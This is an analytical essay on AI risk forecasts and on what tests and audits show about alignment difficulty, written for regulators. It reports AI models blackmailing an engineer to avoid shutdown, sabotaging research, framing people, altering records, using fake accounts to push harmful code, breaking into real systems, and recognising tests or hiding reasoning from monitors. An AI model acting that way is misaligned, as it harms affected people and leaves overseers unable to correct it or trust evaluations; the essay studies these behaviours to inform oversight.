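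The panel's estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance by 2030, and 1% by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 5%. For a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

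The median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a 5.4-fold increase in the odds. The 2023 participants expected much smaller effects from most questions about AI's abilities. One reason for the difference may be that the panel's rapid scenario is extreme, since it assumes that AI can match or surpass the best humans in both cognitive and physical work by 2030.

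### Short timelines and slow progress

For a worried regulator, the pessimistic priors about timing are those on which powerful AI is likely to arrive soon, leaving little time to prepare. These priors are hard to refute, because when a predicted date passes without powerful AI, little is ruled out except arrival by that date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. If the forecast fails, that will favour a hypothesis that gave it no chance over Redwood's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

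*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how forecasters can keep a short timeline despite disappointing evidence. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The correction was reasonable, but it changed the dates and left in place the claim that AI would soon automate its own development. Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

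Evidence of fast progress can be much more decisive against slow timelines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test of that name in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1%. High scores by the end of 2026 would rule out any hypothesis that models will stay near zero on such tasks through that year. But they would only shift the probability that AI will soon do long, poorly specified work, since a model could master the test and still struggle with such work.

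METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. After eleven weeks with internal data and about fifteen interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI.

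One reason to doubt that this could happen is that more research labour may not help much if every idea has to wait for computing power to test it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of this view, which some economists hold, but not the possibility that computing power becomes a bottleneck later. If the measurement is right, it excludes part of the slow end of the range.

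Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If there were a one in ten chance that METR would have reported a doubling despite a strong bottleneck, the likelihood ratio against the bottleneck could not exceed 10, however precise the reported figure. Readers who trust the measurement can therefore rule out strong bottlenecks, while others can only consider them less likely.

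The assessment greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the assessment implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

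One of Lifland and colleagues' methods conditions on METR's estimate by keeping only the simulated futures that match it. This gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The filtering removes slow futures, but those that remain come from a small tail of a model that has just made a bad prediction, and they could not establish why it was wrong. The new dates therefore shift a lot of probability towards short timelines without ruling any of them out.

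Long before METR's assessment, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. This expert opinion can shift a regulator's probability towards short timelines to the extent that Legg knows things the regulator doesn't, but it rules out neither short nor long timelines. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will favour a forecast of 0% over Legg's by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

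Others accept the direction of the AI Futures Project's changes but not their size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs longer than until 2027 or if it fails when 2027 passes uneventfully. Mowshowitz also reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. A regulator that adds Christiano's view to its credal set has a more pessimistic worst-case prior. So far, evidence has ruled out some of the slowest timelines and made the fastest ones more credible.

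A proven bottleneck, such as a limit on computing power that no improvement in software could overcome, would help to rule out short timelines. METR looked for obstacles to further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones.

A maximin regulator's decision about permission depends on the most pessimistic prior, so removing slow priors doesn't change it. Removing them can, however, change decisions that depend on the most optimistic prior. In an earlier example, the regulator refused to spend 1 on preparations that would save 20 if systems abroad were dangerous, because preparing is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 5%, and one adviser put it at 1%. Suppose this adviser had assumed slow progress, and evidence of rapid progress multiplied the adviser's odds of danger by 5.4, as it does for the median expert on the panel. The adviser's probability would rise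 to 5.2%, and the regulator would prepare.

### What forecasts are still good for

Forecasts can be worth much more to the many regulators that do not use maximin. Suppose a regulator adopts the median expert's figures as its probability of danger, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks the two equally likely. With the usual payoffs, permission is worth 7.8 if progress is slow and −1 if it is rapid. Without further information, the regulator permits, for an expected value of 3.4. If it could first learn how fast progress will be, it would permit only in the slow case, raising the expected value by 0.5 to 3.9. These figures are only illustrative, because the risk of catastrophe over a century is not the risk from one system. Still, a forecast of speed could help this regulator even though it would not help one whose p-max is 0.5.

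A forecast can also trigger a policy agreed in advance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company reaches it if it observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause, so a forecast can trigger the policy before anyone has observed a doubling. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has. Such triggers suit regulators who disagree about the probability of catastrophe, because those regulators can still agree on what to do if progress doubles.

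The weakness is that someone has to decide whether the condition holds. A threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's statistical interval for the acceleration, which is 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. A regulator could reduce such disputes by specifying in advance which measure to use and whether the low end, middle or high end of the estimate counts.

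Forecasting studies can also help regulators choose which research to fund. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' most informative questions were mainly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the worried group's were mainly about alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI systems pursue intended goals. Answers that changed only the sceptics' minds would not change a maximin regulator's decision about permission. A regulator seeking evidence that could change that decision should therefore fund alignment research first, because it could change the worried group's minds.

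## What have tests and audits ruled out about alignment difficulty?

The most pessimistic priors about AI usually rest on the belief that nobody will be able to make very capable systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Evidence against that belief could change a maximin regulator's policy. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about alignment since 2023, but almost none of it comes from systems that people can no longer check, which are the systems the most pessimistic hypothesis is about.

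### From easy to impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods available in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, developers can avoid a catastrophe only with a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

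Anthropic thought all three scenarios plausible. It wrote that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Supporters of safety demonstrations want something similar from developers. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody built very powerful systems. If so, good behaviour by today's models is about equally likely in the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios, and does little to distinguish them.

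More recent views are spread along the same range. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a scale drawn up by Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic. At the easy end, alignment is like improving the steam engine, because developers only have to train away faults they can readily detect. Further along, it is like the Apollo programme, and beyond that like P versus NP, a famously hard problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could come close.

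Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is near the middle of this scale, and Lifland's estimate of many years is closer to the hard end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the hard end, having argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Supporters of the optimistic scenario in its original form are harder to find. Even the Anthropic researchers with some of the most encouraging results, described below, call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

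### Evidence that a system is not capable enough

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* rated it "low", a higher rating.

The 2026 rating rests partly on the claim that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments for this. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to be adversarial and its review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, four such arguments can support "very unlikely" if they could fail only for separate reasons. But the first two both depend on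 Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment, so a model that hid it well could undermine both.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

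A catastrophe of this kind requires both misalignment and enough ability to cause it, so the reviewers could accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument. Suppose every prior in the regulator's credal set puts the probability of misalignment at no more than 50%, whatever the system's abilities. If tests show that the probability of sufficient ability is at most 2%, the probability of danger is at most 1%. The regulator can then permit the system, because 1% is far below the permission threshold of 1/11.

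If the next model has a 40% probability of sufficient ability, its probability of danger could be as high as 20%, and the regulator would restrict it even though the evidence about alignment hadn't changed. The regulator starts restricting models when the probability of sufficient ability passes about 18%. Once ability is certain, p-max is 0.5 again, and the regulator needs evidence of alignment with a likelihood ratio above 10 to allow the model.

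Evidence that a present system lacks dangerous abilities can rule out danger from that system, but it becomes outdated as models improve. Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. The evidence will become outdated sooner if progress is speeding up, as METR estimated in November.

Evidence from public use has a similar weakness. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a regulator deciding whether to permit a release would not yet have it. It is also weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

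### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

A regulator needs evidence about a capable system's aims to rule out danger from it. Some of the best evidence comes from attempts to fix a failure that Anthropic found in 2025. It placed models in invented situations where they could achieve their goals only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from several companies often chose to do harm. Anthropic concluded that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent such behaviour.

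*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's initial training took place before the blackmail study came out, so the training text could not have included descriptions of the tests. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour and the amount of retraining text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

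| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. Training on the advice examples still worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how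 Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward good results.

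These results nearly exclude the pessimistic hypothesis that safety training only teaches a model how to behave in situations like the ones it has practised. If that were true, training on 3 million tokens of advice should have made little difference to the test results. Direct practice did have this limitation, however. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The blackmail results alone would have given a regulator no reason to prefer one model to the other.

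*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over to very different situations, and Lindsey describes how often it fails to. The experiments also used older, mostly smaller models, while Lindsey's statement draws on more recent experience. How often training carries over matters more to a regulator than whether it can, because a method that works only sometimes gives little assurance in situations that nobody can check. Such a method is still useful to a developer who can check the result. Kutasov and colleagues accept this, and say that Anthropic's audits cannot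 yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

Faults that researchers can measure are becoming easier to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about half an hour at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

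This is good evidence that fixing a fault is no longer the main difficulty once the fault can be measured reliably. Finding the fault may still be hard. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations. The model had also become much better at recognising tests.

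Recognising a test is no proof of bad intentions, since a well-behaved model can notice one too. The problem is that it makes a good result easier to get. Suppose a test clears 90% of aligned systems. It clears 10% of misaligned systems that don't recognise it, as forecast A did, but 90% of those that do. The value of a clear verdict then depends on how often misaligned systems recognise the test:

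| Misaligned systems that recognise the test | Likelihood ratio of a clear verdict | A 50% prior of misalignment falls to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 48% |

Whether more tests would help depends on how test recognition is spread across misaligned systems. If each misaligned system recognises a random half of its tests, four clear verdicts have a combined ratio of about 10.5, just enough for a regulator with a p-max of 0.5. If half of all misaligned systems recognise every test, those systems are a case of hidden danger and keep the ratio below 2 however many tests are run. Their share may grow as models improve, so a test that was informative for one model could be nearly worthless for its successor, even if both get the same score.

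Evaluators have not settled how much alignment test results change when models recognise that they are being tested. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was that such recognition might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would improve the scores, so the scores alone can't show which is responsible.

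One way to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, since it may say so there. This is becoming less reliable. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and safety tests, which reports that the model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can think about a test without writing the thought down, its failure to mention one is weaker evidence that it took the situation to be real.

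Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Hubinger argues that this should hold up better because a more capable model can act better in a test but isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test while it does so. This argument is theoretical, so regulators would still need measured error rates before they could rely on the monitoring.

### What misbehaviour counts against

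Observed failures are strong evidence against the 2023 version of the optimistic scenario. If the training methods of 2023 had been largely sufficient, the blackmail results of 2025 would have been very surprising. Kutasov and colleagues trace those results to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but not for models that act on their own.

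The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model with no bad aims might have done the same if it believed the testers. Anthropic at first leaned towards this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's account of a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, a statement it later walked back. The incidents show that models can do real damage when they misjudge their situation, which is a reason for caution whatever their aims.

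Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Incidents of that kind are therefore unlikely to be frequent in those records. But finding all four is limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because a search that caught only 48% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

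Failures like these help much less in distinguishing the intermediate scenario from the pessimistic one, because both predict that current models will sometimes misbehave. Hubinger points out that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been the easy kind, in that models often stated their bad reasons in writing and researchers could bring the behaviour out with invented scenarios. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers can list only the failures they have detected, so the list would contain only detectable failures even if others existed.

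### Which hypotheses remain

Hubinger's own estimates show how far the evidence had moved one well-informed person by late 2025. In early 2024, he gave probabilities that three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
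| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet |

Using the midpoint of each range, the change in the first row corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The evidence therefore changed the probability of this hypothesis but did not rule it out, and Hubinger had worried about this hypothesis least. The source he considers most serious had barely been tested, because developers had done little training of that kind. He expected them to do more, so this part of the assessment will become outdated soonest.

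Some researchers think the evidence already supports a more optimistic range. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which encourages them to think the methods will keep working. How much this should move a pessimist depends on what the pessimist predicted. Five successes in a row are evidence against a 10% chance of breakdown with each new model, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, but they give no reason to doubt that a breakdown will come only when models surpass human ability.

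Yudkowsky and Soares would narrow the range from the other side, by dropping the hypotheses under which something like current methods is enough. The failures of 2025 and 2026 don't justify dropping them, because developers have corrected many of the faults they could measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to distrust a narrow range on either side. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

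The evidence counts more against the most optimistic views of alignment difficulty than against the most pessimistic ones, partly because the optimistic views are easier to refute. The claim that existing training is enough is false if capable models trained that way keep misbehaving seriously. To refute the claim that no available method works beyond human ability, someone would have to align a system that exceeds human ability and show that they had done so.

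| Hypothesis | Effect of the evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Safety training based on conversations is enough for models that act on their own | Excluded |
| Safety training never carries over to unfamiliar situations | Excluded for the models tested |
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned agent | Less likely |
| Current methods, steadily improved, will be enough | Still possible, with evidence on both sides |
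| Alignment needs an effort on the scale of Apollo | Still possible |
| No available method works for systems beyond human ability | Almost unchanged |

Whether a maximin regulator grants permission depends on the last hypothesis, and ruling it out would take a different kind of result. Hubinger proposes building models with known faults that can be found only by inspecting their internals, and using them to improve detection and training methods. Researchers could turn this into a blind trial in which one team plants hidden misalignment in some of the models and a second team, without knowing which ones, tries to find it and train it away. To satisfy a regulator with a p-max of 0.5, the second team would have to meet the same standard as a developer using a test like B, with no misses among about 32 affected models. The trial would also have to include models that outperform the second team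 at the relevant tasks, because the hypothesis is about systems that people cannot check for themselves.

Even if audits caught every planted fault, they might miss misalignment that arises naturally in training. Even a one in five chance of that would be too high for this regulator. Researchers could reduce the doubt by predicting from a model's internal workings, before testing its behaviour, which faults ordinary training had produced. If those predictions stayed accurate as models grew more capable than their overseers, the most pessimistic hypothesis would become very hard to defend.
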